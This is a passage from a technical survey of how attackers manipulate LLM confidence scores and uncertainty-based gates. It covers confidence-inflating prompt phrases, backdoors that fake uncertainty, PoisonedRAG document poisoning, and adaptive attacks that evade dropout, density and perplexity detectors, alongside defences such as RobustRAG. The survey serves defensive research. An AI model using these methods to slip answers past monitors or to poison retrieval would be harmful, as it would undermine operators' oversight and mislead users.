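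An attacker who needs to change a model's confidence score can do so by asking. Obadinma and Zhu added short phrases to the user's question telling the model how confident to be. A line claiming complete confidence raised GPT-3.5's mean score from about 69% to 100% when it answered directly or reasoned first, and to 97.4% when it gave a number for each step. Asking for a low score reduced the direct method's score from about 94% to 32%. Across all the phrases, decreases averaged 21 points for Llama-3-8B and 27 for GPT-3.5, while increases averaged less than 7 for both.

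Even a small rise in stated confidence can be enough to get an answer past the gate. If every answer at the support desk came with a stated confidence of 100%, the gate would release all 10,000, and selective risk would rise from 3% to 14.1%. An operator could reduce the risk of manipulation by asking for the score in a separate call that leaves out the customer's text, but the scorer would then have to judge an answer without seeing the question.

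Persuasion gives more mixed results. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) had models rate their confidence from 0 to 5 while a persuader argued against their answers over several rounds. For answers that models eventually abandoned, average confidence started at 4.2 and fell each round until the model changed its answer. A gate that checked confidence every round might catch this decline, but one that checked only the final answer could miss it.

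In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played both the persuader and the model being persuaded. Appeals to authority weakened its belief in some facts, while a large number of plausible arguments worked better on others. This experiment measured belief, but testing a confidence gate requires measuring belief and confidence together. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) proposes a test of both, in which a judge model reads a neutral argument and a persuasive false one, chooses between them, and rates its certainty from 1 to 5.

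Hu and Su's fake conversations, in which several supposed colleagues agreed on the same wrong option, remain the clearest evidence that false authority can get wrong answers past a gate. Retrieved documents can supply similar false support.

*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models assigned a higher probability to their chosen option when they reasoned first than when they answered directly, especially when that option was wrong. In one example, the model's confidence rose by about 10 points even though its reasoning was flawed. An attacker who could get the model to adopt a plausible but false argument might gain the same increase, though the paper didn't test this.

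### The same prompt against many signals

Bakman and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They put an instruction to answer with conviction before each trivia or school mathematics question, then measured how well each confidence score still ranked right answers above wrong ones. They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, and used an automated search to find the instruction's wording for GPT-4o-mini.

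The instruction weakened many of the scores, while typos and earlier chat messages had little effect on most of them. Scores based on token probabilities suffered most on GPT-4o-mini, and those based on agreement between samples held up best. This is some evidence that agreement is harder to manipulate, but the attack was weak. The prompt was designed to make the model sound sure, not to make it repeat one particular wrong answer, which is how an attacker beats an agreement gate.

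An attacker can also choose an unusual kind of question. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds using one type of question, applied them to another, and compared the share of wrong answers each threshold was supposed to catch with the share it caught. The table shows the average gap in percentage points when Llama-3-8B answered trivia questions.

| Signal | Threshold set on trivia | Threshold set on school mathematics |
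|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 3.0 | 10.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| Agreement between samples (one common formula) | 4.1 | 16.9 |
| Probe on activations | 4.6 | 14.2 |
| Model's own estimate that the answer is true | 3.5 | 25.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 28.0 |

Semantic entropy did best, and stated confidence was unreliable even on familiar questions. The formula also matters, since other agreement scores had gaps of 6.9 to 19.1 points in the last column. These results involved no attacker, but an operator who aims to catch 80% of mistakes and falls 28 points short already gives a fraudster a good chance of success.

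### Attackers who can change the model

An attacker with access to a model's weights can manipulate its confidence with little change to the input. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, hid a backdoor in four open models by fine-tuning them on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half of the questions contained a trigger, which was a short inserted string, a small change of wording or a change of style. On those questions, the training pushed the probabilities of all the options toward equality while keeping the original answer most likely. The models behaved normally on the rest.

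With the inserted string, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for three models and 97.2% for the fourth. Any increase in uncertainty counted as a success, so these figures don't measure how many answers would have crossed a threshold. If the attack worked completely on a question with six options, the top answer would have a probability only just above 17%. Mirage uses almost the same training target, but applies it to a group of people instead of to inputs containing a trigger.

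Stated confidence may be open to the same manipulation. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inflated stated confidence in two models to a small set of components in the middle and later layers. Adjusting those components while the models ran made their stated confidence much better calibrated. An attacker could presumably amplify the same components to make a model more overconfident.

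### Combining signals

Bakman and colleagues also found that averaging several scores predicted mistakes noticeably better than single scores. This makes sense if the scores fail on different questions. If two signals each release 10% of wrong answers, requiring answers to pass both would release only 1% if the signals' failures were independent, but the full 10% if they always failed together.

An attack tends to make confidence signals fail together. Pushing a model's probabilities toward one wrong answer raises that answer's token probability and agreement score and lowers semantic entropy. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes that semantic entropy and a method that checks samples against each other both depend only on what one model is likely to output. The image border in *Forced Deferral* lowered three scores at once, although the attack was not aimed at any of them specifically.

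Confidence signals can also share weaknesses when there is no attacker. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 signals on five models, and their performance consistently fell when the uncertainty came from something other than gaps in the model's knowledge.

The way an operator combines signals also favours one attack over the other. Requiring every signal to pass makes the gate harder to evade, but lets an attacker force escalation by lowering any one score. If one passing signal is enough, an attacker has to lower every score to force escalation, but needs to raise only one to evade the gate. The operator of a refund desk would probably require every signal to pass and pay for the extra reviews. That rule would be expensive in a cascade built to save money, because users could trigger the strong model by lowering whichever signal was easiest to move.

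## How do planted documents make a model confidently wrong?

An attacker can also manipulate a model's confidence through the documents it reads. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a language model with documents from outside its training data. For each question, a component called a retriever searches a database for the few passages closest in meaning to the question, and the model answers with those passages in its prompt.

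Someone other than the user can plant a document. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers who edit Wikipedia pages, publish websites that a search engine indexes, or, as insiders, add files to a company's private database. It cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

An attacker who plants documents never has to send a query. Honest users send the queries, so inspecting them won't reveal the attack, and blocking accounts after repeated refusals won't stop it. Suppose the support desk's model reads help articles and posts from a customer forum. One post that misstates the refund deadline could make the model approve late claims from people who have never seen the post.

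### Retrieval and generation

In the PoisonedRAG attack, the attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes texts that each meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the retriever returns the text for that question. The generation condition is that the model gives the false answer when given only that text.

A planted text must rank high enough to be retrieved, and it must contain the false answer. A text that only repeats the question ranks very high but contains no answer, while a false article worded differently from the question may rank too low. Zou and colleagues therefore joined two pieces of text, one to rank high and one to give the false answer. GPT-4 wrote the second piece in fewer than three attempts on average. The attacker didn't need access to the database or to the model that would read the text.

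The tests used 100 questions from each of three sets, with databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The attack planted five texts per question, and the retriever returned five passages. PaLM 2, then a leading Google model, gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three sets. Without the attack, it answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly. On seven other models, including GPT-4, the attack succeeded on 88% to 98% of questions. All of these models are now obsolete.

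Control tests showed that both conditions matter. Planting only the bare question, which the retriever almost always returned, produced the chosen answer at most 6% of the time. Planting only the false article produced that answer for 57% to 100% of questions, depending on the question set, because the retriever often found the article anyway.

### How many texts it takes

With five planted texts and five retrieved passages, almost all the text the model read was planted, including 96% of the retrieved passages on the first question set. Operators build RAG systems so that the model follows its documents, and a model that does so in this situation will be wrong.

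*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among the retrieved passages. It proposes a successor, CorruptRAG, whose planted text can also change the answers to related questions the attacker didn't target.

The original attack, PoisonedRAG, can work even when the planted texts don't outnumber the correct ones. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, placed one PoisonedRAG passage among ten search results. Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave the attacker's answer to 80% of questions from RealtimeQA, a set about recent events, and to 37% from Natural Questions, one of the sets that Zou and colleagues used. Llama-2-7B did so for 76% and 38%, respectively. Larger models may be harder to mislead with one passage.

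Some models decline to answer when the evidence looks bad. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tested six models against five families of poisoning attack and sorted the responses into abstentions, answers that followed the planted text, and answers with no traceable source. On Natural Questions, open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 often followed the planted text, while GPT-4o-mini sometimes followed it and sometimes abstained. The mix of responses depended more on the model and question set than on the attack.

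Zou and colleagues tried several defences, and none worked well. Paraphrasing the question before retrieval lowered the attack's success from 97% to 87% on the first question set and from 91% to 79% on the third. A filter for improbable text couldn't separate planted texts from real ones, because a language model had written the planted texts in fluent prose. Removing duplicate texts had no effect.

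The attack also succeeded on 74% to 78% of questions against CRAG, a version of RAG in which a small model rates the retrieved passages before the main model uses them. This step is close to a confidence gate on the evidence, but the rating reflects how relevant a passage is to the question, and the attacker's passages are highly relevant.

### Fitting the context

A gate on a RAG system needs the chance that an answer y is true. Token probabilities instead give

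P(y | q, C),

the probability of writing y after reading the question q and the passages C. If the passages consistently support a false answer, a model that uses them well will give that answer a high probability. Whoever writes C can therefore raise the score without knowing what the score is or where the threshold lies. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because every sample starts from the same passages.

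Several passages that agree look like stronger evidence than one, and they are when the sources are honest and independent. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and each passage independently has an 80% chance of being right. If three passages agree, the chance that they are right is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98.5%. The model also sees three agreeing passages when they all copy one source, but then the chance is still only 80%. It sees the same thing when one attacker wrote all three, and then their agreement is worthless as evidence.

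Bad retrieval is easier to notice when no attacker is involved. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when every retrieved passage was unhelpful, accuracy fell and the model's confidence became more spread out, while one helpful passage raised accuracy and made confidence more concentrated. An operator can therefore use a low score as a sign that the search failed. Attackers intend a planted passage to affect the model as a helpful one does.

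Uncertainty is an unreliable warning even in ordinary use. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) proposes rules for uncertainty measures, one of which is that uncertainty should rise when retrieval changes an answer for the worse. In all nine of the paper's tests of this rule, semantic entropy fell instead, by 10% to 36%. An agreement gate would therefore have been more likely to release the answers that retrieval had made worse.

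An operator could check the retrieved documents as well as the answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) uses a language model to judge whether the documents are enough to infer an answer, and a system with this check could abstain when they aren't. But the check doesn't test whether the documents are true. PoisonedRAG's generation condition requires a planted text to produce the attacker's chosen answer on its own, so a text that meets it would usually count as sufficient even if it is false.

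### Confidence under poisoning

Most studies of poisoned retrieval count wrong answers and don't record how confident the system was. The few that measure confidence use small samples, indirect measures or settings other than document search.

The most direct test is in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), where a model answered questions about building rules and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It gave the top rating to 95% of its answers when the documents were clean and to 75% when the attacker had planted false ones. The share of top-rated answers that were strictly correct fell from 91.4% to 61.6%.

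With the poisoned documents, a gate that released only answers rated 5 would defer more often and release more errors. Its coverage would fall from 95% to 75%, and its selective risk would rise from 8.6% to 38.4%. The threshold can't be raised, because 5 is the top of the scale. The ratings also stopped separating right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC on the poisoned documents was 0.489, slightly worse than chance. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

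The same study tested a separate scorer, a model that judges whether the documents support the answer. Without the study's retrieval defence, the scorer's AUROC was 0.21. Wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones because the planted text supported the wrong answers. With the defence, the AUROC was 0.58, which is still a weak signal.

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, studied how assertively models word their mistakes. GPT-4o correctly answered 74 of 100 questions about common misconceptions without any documents. It got 28 of those 74 wrong when given three relevant Wikipedia passages, and 42 wrong when given three false passages. The 28 errors with real passages suggest that some of those passages were unhelpful, and that false content explains only part of the 42 errors.

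Yigit-Sert then graded the wording of each wrong answer from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. When all three passages were false, wrong answers scored about 1.6 points higher than wrong answers based on the Wikipedia passages, for both GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Since the scale stops at 2, most of the wrong answers based on Wikipedia passages must have been hedged. One false passage among three added 1.2 points for GPT-4o and 0.9 for Llama, even though the prompt told the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

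These grades came from reading the answers by hand, so they don't show how token probabilities changed. But a user who judges an answer by its tone, or a gate that checks for hedging words, would be more likely to accept mistakes made with poisoned documents in the context.

A correct passage doesn't necessarily make a model doubt a false one beside it. *NOVA* (2026) compared two open models' stated confidence when they read only a correct passage and when they also read passages that contradicted it. The contradiction should have lowered their confidence, but average confidence was similar in both cases, and calibration was much worse with the contradicting passages.

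### Raising the threshold

In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a complete gate, though with web pages instead of document search. They studied decision models, which return a choice and its probability without writing out any reasoning. In each of 1,440 artificial tasks, the model saw a page with some figures and a few buttons, and had to press the button with the right result. The attacker controlled only a comment on the page, which stated a false result in one version and gave a false account of what the figures meant in another.

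The table shows what a gate would release from Jev 1.13, a decision model from the company TypeSafe AI.

| | No attack | False result | False meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released at a threshold of 0.8 | 1,251 | 924 | 700 |
| Errors among those released | 0.7% | 75.3% | 83.7% |
| Released at a threshold of 0.95 | 1,091 | 484 | 350 |
| Errors among those released | 0.2% | 95.9% | 90.6% |

Raising the threshold made the gate safer on ordinary pages but more dangerous on attacked ones. The attacks lowered the model's confidence in the answers it still got right, so the stricter threshold removed most of them and kept many of the wrong ones. Under the false-result attack, the gate released only 20 right answers at a threshold of 0.95.

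Li and colleagues took tasks that each of four models had solved without an attack, and counted how many of the new errors had a confidence score of at least 0.8. In six of the eight combinations of model and attack, most of the new errors scored that high. The share was lowest, at 16%, for OpenAI's Luna Decisions with false meanings, where the gate would have caught most of the errors.

Telling the models to weigh outside comments cautiously had mixed effects. For Jev 1.13, it cut the success rate of false results from 62% to 44% but raised that of false meanings from 61% to 67%. Telling the model to ignore outside information cut the success rate to about 10% on average, but a RAG system can't use that instruction because it relies on the outside information it retrieves.

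Switching to a chat model that reasons briefly helped much more. On 96 attacked pages, with the cautious instruction, Luna Decisions got 38.5% right. GPT-6 Luna, a chat model with the same base, got 95.8% right after writing an average of about 28 tokens of reasoning, but took 1.9 seconds per decision instead of 0.3. With reasoning switched off, it got 68.8% right, so reasoning explains only about half of the improvement.

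In these tasks, though, the true figures were always on the page, and a model that checked the comment against them could reject it. When an attacker has filled the retrieved passages with false text, a model reasoning over them can check them only against what it learned in training, which may be out of date or missing.

### Five passages and a vote

Suppose a retriever returns five passages, and every one that wasn't planted leads to the right answer. A system can have the model read each passage separately, rather than all together, and take a majority vote on the answers. The winning answer's share of the votes serves as the confidence score.

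| Planted passages | Votes, right to wrong | Answer | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 to 0 | Right | 100% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | Right | 80% |
| 2 | 3 to 2 | Right | 60% |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | Wrong | 60% |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | Wrong | 80% |
| 5 | 0 to 5 | Wrong | 100% |

If two of the five passages are false, the correct answer wins the vote 3 to 2, but if a third is false, the false answer wins by the same margin. The score is 60% in both cases, so an operator who sees only the tally can't tell whether the winning answer is correct. A fourth false passage raises the score to 80%, and a fifth raises it to 100%, the same score that five accurate passages would produce.

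A gate with a threshold of 80% would defer close votes, so an attacker who could plant only three texts would not get their answer released, but one who could plant four would. With the gate in place, though, just two planted texts would force a review every time someone asked the question, so an attacker could fill the reviewers' queue with honest users' queries.

The vote still has one advantage over reading everything together, because the model reads each passage separately and a planted one can change only its own vote. When the model reads five passages at once, a single persuasive one can determine the whole answer, as the tests with one planted passage in ten showed.

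### RobustRAG

Xiang and colleagues used this limit to build RobustRAG, a defence with a guarantee. It gets an answer from each retrieved passage in isolation, then aggregates the answers in a way that caps the influence of any single one. The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the whole system and can write anything in up to k′ of the retrieved passages.

When retrieved passages vote on the answer to a multiple-choice question, an attacker's k′ planted passages push the k′ lowest-ranked honest ones out of the retrieved list. If the leading answer among the remaining honest passages is ahead of the runner-up by more than k′ votes, the planted passages can't change the winner, whatever they contain.

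If two of five passages are planted, three honest ones remain. If all three support the right answer, its lead is 3, which is more than the number of planted passages, so the answer is safe. If one of the three yields no answer, the lead is only 2, and the attacker can force a tie. The right answer is then no longer guaranteed, even though two of the three honest passages support it.

Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then answers from the remaining keywords without seeing any passage. Another version has the model read each passage separately and adds up the resulting token probabilities at every step. A probability can't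 exceed 1, so no passage can add more than 1 to any token's total.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with ten passages. In the certified column, one of the ten is planted. Certified accuracy is the share of questions on which the answer provably stays correct whatever the planted passage contains. The multiple-choice row uses the vote, and the other rows use keywords.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
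|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, RealtimeQA | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers, RealtimeQA | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The defence reduces accuracy only slightly on questions with short answers. The largest loss on any model was 7 points, and with only 100 questions per set, differences of one to three points are too small to be meaningful. Scores for biographies fell more, by up to 15 points with Mistral, because a good paragraph draws on several passages and the keywords leave out much of their detail. RobustRAG also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer.

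The certified figures are much lower than the ordinary ones because they are calculated for the worst possible passage. Against the real PoisonedRAG passage, Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA was 16% with ordinary RAG and 72% with the keyword version, and the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 15%.

The guarantee depends on the number of planted passages. RobustRAG could certify nothing when five of the ten passages were false, and Zou and colleagues' attacker planted five texts for every question. Xiang and colleagues argue that web search is safer because an attacker will rarely control many of the top results. This argument is weaker for a small company database, where one insider could easily add five files.

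RobustRAG is also less suited to questions whose answers combine facts from different passages, because no single passage is enough. Xiang and colleagues tested it only on questions that a single passage can answer. Reading passages in groups of three removed the 7-point loss but weakened the guarantee, since one false passage could then corrupt a whole group.

An operator also can't use the certificate as a confidence score for live answers, because computing it requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean. Certified accuracy measures only how robust the system is on test questions.

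### Filtering by date

Voting fails once most of the retrieved passages are false, so the remaining defence is to keep false passages from being retrieved. *TRIS* (2026) proposes a three-layer filter for this stage. Another option is to prefer recent documents. This could also remove accidental errors, because old documents can mislead a model without any attacker.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested models on 317 questions, each with one current document and two outdated ones in the index. The outdated documents made models abandon correct answers they had given without retrieval. Re-ranking the documents by date reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points.

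That result required correct dates. When the experiment supplied wrong dates, re-ranking never selected the current document and did worse than ignoring dates. An attacker can put any date on a planted text. Xiang and colleagues leave timestamps and search rankings out of their defence because an attacker could manipulate both.

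## Can uncertainty detect adversarial inputs?

An attacker can put any date on a planted document but can't directly set how uncertain the model will be when it reads the document. Because uncertainty therefore seems harder to forge, researchers have used it to look for adversarial inputs, which are altered, usually slightly, to cause a wrong answer. The operator measures the network's uncertainty about each input and rejects those above a threshold. These detectors often catch attackers who don't know about them, but an attacker who does know can design inputs to fool the detector as well as the model.

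### Why an attack should look unfamiliar

Real photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. Researchers picture them as lying on a thin curved surface, called the data manifold, inside the space of all images. A network trains only on points from this surface, so if an attack pushes an image off it, the network has to extrapolate, and a good uncertainty measure should be high.

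Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), at the security company Symantec, tested this idea in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. One of their two measures was density, meaning how close an image's values in the network's last hidden layer come to those of training images with the same label. The other used dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. They left dropout on after training, ran each image through the network 50 times, and measured how much the outputs varied:

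U(x) = (1/T) Σᵢ ŷᵢ·ŷᵢ − ȳ·ȳ.

Here T is the number of runs, ŷᵢ is the list of label probabilities from run i, and ȳ is the average of those lists. If half the runs give two labels 90% and 10% and the other half give them 10% and 90%, U is 0.32. If all the runs give 90% and 10%, U is 0, even if the answer is wrong.

A detector that combined both measures had an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST handwritten digits, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 photographs and 90.2% on house numbers. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random unattacked one.

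In the same experiments, Feinman and colleagues ran one attack in two versions, one that stopped as soon as the label changed and one that kept pushing well past that point. On CIFAR-10, dropout uncertainty was higher for the altered image than for the original in 83.4% of cases with the first version, but in only 4.0% with the second. Density still distinguished the second version's images, falling in 98.8% of cases. But an attacker has to push past the point where the label changes to get a wrong answer through a confidence gate, so dropout uncertainty failed on the kind of attack that could get through.

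### Which uncertainty to measure

A network can be unsure because an image is ambiguous, such as a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7, or because the image is unlike its training data. Only unfamiliarity suggests an attack. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, showed that entropy mixes the two cases up. They preferred mutual information:

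I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σᵢ H(pᵢ),

where H is entropy, pᵢ is the output of run i and p̄ is the average output. Suppose every dropout run gives the scrawl a 50% chance of being a 1 and a 50% chance of being a 7. The entropy of the average is 0.69, but I is 0 because the runs agree. If half the runs are 99% sure of a 1 and half are 99% sure of a 7, the average and its entropy are the same as before, but I rises to 0.64. Smith and Gal also showed that the variance U is roughly proportional to mutual information, which may be why it had worked for Feinman and colleagues.

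The formula also implies that mutual information can't exceed H(p̄), the entropy of the average output, because entropy is never negative. An attack that makes the average output very confident therefore lowers this limit too, so mutual information will be low even if the attacker knows nothing about it.

On photographs of cats and dogs, entropy did far worse than chance at detecting attacks. Under one iterative attack, its AUROC with dropout was 0.07, so an attacked photograph had lower entropy than an unattacked one about 93% of the time. A detector that flagged unusually confident answers would have caught that attack, but attackers could evade it by stopping at an ordinary level of confidence. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.73 against the iterative attacks and 0.49 to 0.56, about chance, against a simple one-step attack. None of the attacks was designed to keep mutual information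 low.

Smith and Gal also mapped uncertainty across a compressed, two-dimensional version of the digit data. They found "holes" away from the real digits, where the network was confident about meaningless images, including one it classified as a 2. Combining several separately trained dropout networks closed some of these holes, but Smith and Gal didn't claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence.

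### Adding the detector to the attack

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, by Carlini and Wagner (2017), shows how an attacker can take a detector into account. An ordinary targeted attack looks for an image x′ that is close to the original x and that the network assigns to a chosen wrong label t. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for label i. The loss ℓ falls as the target label's score rises relative to the highest score among the other labels, and stops falling once the target leads by κ, so a larger κ gives a more confident wrong answer. The constant c sets the trade-off between producing the wrong label and keeping the change to the input small, and the attacker finds it by trying different values.

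A detector that rejects inputs with U(x′) above τ adds one more condition. The attacker can write it as a penalty that is zero below the threshold:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c·(ℓ(x′) + max(U(x′) − τ, 0)).

Carlini and Wagner used this form against the density detector, with the negative logarithm of the density in place of U. They first found an image that the network misclassified and then adjusted it until the detector accepted it. On the digits, this required changes nearly twice as large as those needed to fool an undefended network, and people could begin to notice them. On CIFAR-10, the detector failed even against an ordinary attack, because 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than the originals.

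The dropout detector was harder to beat. Carlini and Wagner first treated "adversarial" as an extra label whose score rose with U, and ran their usual attack on the result. The detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to the way U is calculated from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no value of c balanced the parts of the objective and the search stalled.

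Their next version left U out. They drew K copies of the network, each with a different fixed dropout pattern, and minimised the sum of the copies' losses:

ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x′).

If every copy gives the wrong label t, a new dropout pattern will very probably give it too, so the runs agree and U is close to zero. An agreement gate on a language model has the same weakness.

The table follows the dropout detector through these tests. On the digits, its false alarm rate was below 1%.

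| Attack | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Two weak attacks, digits | 96% |
| Stronger attack that ignored the detector, digits | 75% |
| Stronger attack that ignored the detector, CIFAR-10 | 95% |
| First attack aimed at the detector | 60% |
| Final attack aimed at the detector | 2% |

The detector did force attackers to make larger changes. These had to be about 1.8 times as large on the digits, which brought them near the point where people notice, and about five times as large on CIFAR-10, where they were still invisible. Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested, they considered this the only one they hadn't completely broken. An attacker without access to the network could train a substitute on different data, and 90% of the digits that fooled the substitute also fooled the real system. Making the changes 15% larger raised this to 98%.

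Against attackers with full access, five of the ten detectors added no protection, three added a little and two helped only on simple data. Some had also appeared more effective than they were. One relied on the border pixels of the digit images, which are almost always black and which attacks tend to lighten slightly. On CIFAR-10, it found no difference between attacked and natural images. Another, a second network that reads the main network's inner layers, caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, which was also not designed to evade the detector, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

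### Random and non-differentiable defences

Gradient-based attacks require information about how each small change to the input affects the objective. A defence can hide this information by adding randomness or a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, but attackers have standard ways around both.

For randomness, they average the gradient over many random draws r₁ to rₙ:

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x).

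This is called expectation over transformation. The sum over dropout copies does much the same. For a step without a gradient, the attacker runs the real step to compute the output, but substitutes a smooth function to compute the gradient. If the step only cleans up an image and returns nearly the same one, the substitute can return its input unchanged.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) show in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that using only one of these methods can weaken an attack. A defence called ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its designers attacked it with a smooth substitute for the reconstruction but didn't average over the deletions. When Tramèr and colleagues repeated this attack, accuracy fell to 35%. When they also averaged over 40 random draws at every step, it fell to 15%.

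Randomness can also let an attacker succeed without altering the input. Tramèr and colleagues studied a randomised classifier that misclassified unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier made an error.

### Defences that had passed their own tests

By 2020, nearly every paper that proposed a defence also tested an adaptive attack on it. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had such tests, and got past all thirteen with existing techniques. The original tests often reused an attack designed for another defence, or optimised an objective that didn't match the attacker's goal.

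One of the thirteen was a detector that added noise to an image and rejected it if the network's raw scores changed too much. Its designers claimed it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues split its statistic into two parts. The first is large when noise often changes the answer, as it does for images just past the boundary between labels. The second is large when the network is unusually confident, as it is when an attack pushes an image far past that boundary.

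An attacker needs an image that is ordinary in both respects, so Tramèr and colleagues picked a normal image from another class and altered the input until the model gave both images matching raw scores. This cut the detection rate to 17%. Averaging over the noise as well cut it to 0%, so the detector flagged the attacks less often than it flagged ordinary images. The same approach would defeat a detector that flagged overconfident answers.

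Some defences were only partly broken, including one that used detectors trained on attacked images. At a 5% false alarm rate, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for another. Tramèr and colleagues thought further large reductions were unlikely, partly because the defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking. Theory suggests that detectors in general do so badly because robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification.

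These experiments are old and used networks far smaller than current ones. Newer models have the same basic problem, as Khanmohammadi and colleagues showed in 2026 with models that answer questions about images.

Such an attack may no longer require expertise. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automatic tool could replace an attack designed by hand for each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language model agents can break published image defences without help, and describes the task as hard but not intractable for models of the time. If agents can do it reliably, operators can't count on attackers lacking the expertise.

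### Detecting altered text

Text attacks replace words, misspell them or add new ones. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, found that detectors of these attacks relied on the attack programs stopping as soon as the label changes. Stopping there leaves the top two labels with nearly equal scores, and the detectors were mostly picking up these near-ties.

Yin and colleagues continued their attacks until the model gave the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9, or 0.7 on one dataset, about as high as its predictions get on normal text. This hardly affected the quality of the text. On a five-point scale, people rated how well the attacks preserved meaning at 3.90 and 4.08 on two datasets, compared with 3.96 and 4.11 for attacks that stopped early.

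Against the confident attacks, one leading detector had F1 scores between 31 and 48. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Yin and colleagues call this worse than random guessing, which seems too harsh. If these scores use the paper's usual 10% false alarm rate, the detector caught about 20% to 35% of the attacks, while random flagging would catch 10%.

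Their own detector measures how much a classifier's output varies with dropout on, and how much probability the original label loses when random words are masked. It kept more than 90% of its performance against the confident attacks. But those attacks aimed only for high probability and didn't try to keep either measure low, so they were not adaptive attacks on this detector. The tests also used 10 dropout runs and up to 100 masked copies per input, which would be expensive in a cascade meant to save money.

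### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter flags text that is improbable on average across a whole message, so it can miss one strange phrase in a long message. Windowed versions compute the average over short stretches and use the highest value.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that both kinds of perplexity filter caught every string from an optimiser that ignores fluency, and passed all the prompts in the set used to choose the threshold. When the attacker used shorter strings to keep perplexity down, 17% to 32% of them, depending on length, got past a filter with a ten-token window. Strings that passed didn't necessarily succeed as attacks, because the optimiser struggled to achieve both low perplexity and its original goal. Shafran and colleagues' router attack faced the same tradeoff.

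Perplexity is much less useful against fluent hostile text. In *ADDMU*'s tests, it caught between 31% and 76% of the texts altered by one word-substitution attack, depending on the dataset, with false alarms capped at 10%. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which studied instructions hidden in emails that Google's Gemini models read, reports that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well on unreadable text and poorly on readable text. It also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) tested a perplexity filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. The filter perfectly separated natural prompts from jailbreaks designed without it in mind, but jailbreaks adapted to evade it had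 lower perplexity than natural prompts.

*Speedbumps* (2026) studies attacks on speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft text that a larger one checks. It notes that an attacker can still get past perplexity detection by adding a fluency term to the objective, and that false alarms are a drawback of filtering either inputs or responses. Operators can instead monitor for falling response quality, but they need a reliable measure of normal quality and enough attacked queries to notice the drop.

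### Watching uncertainty token by token

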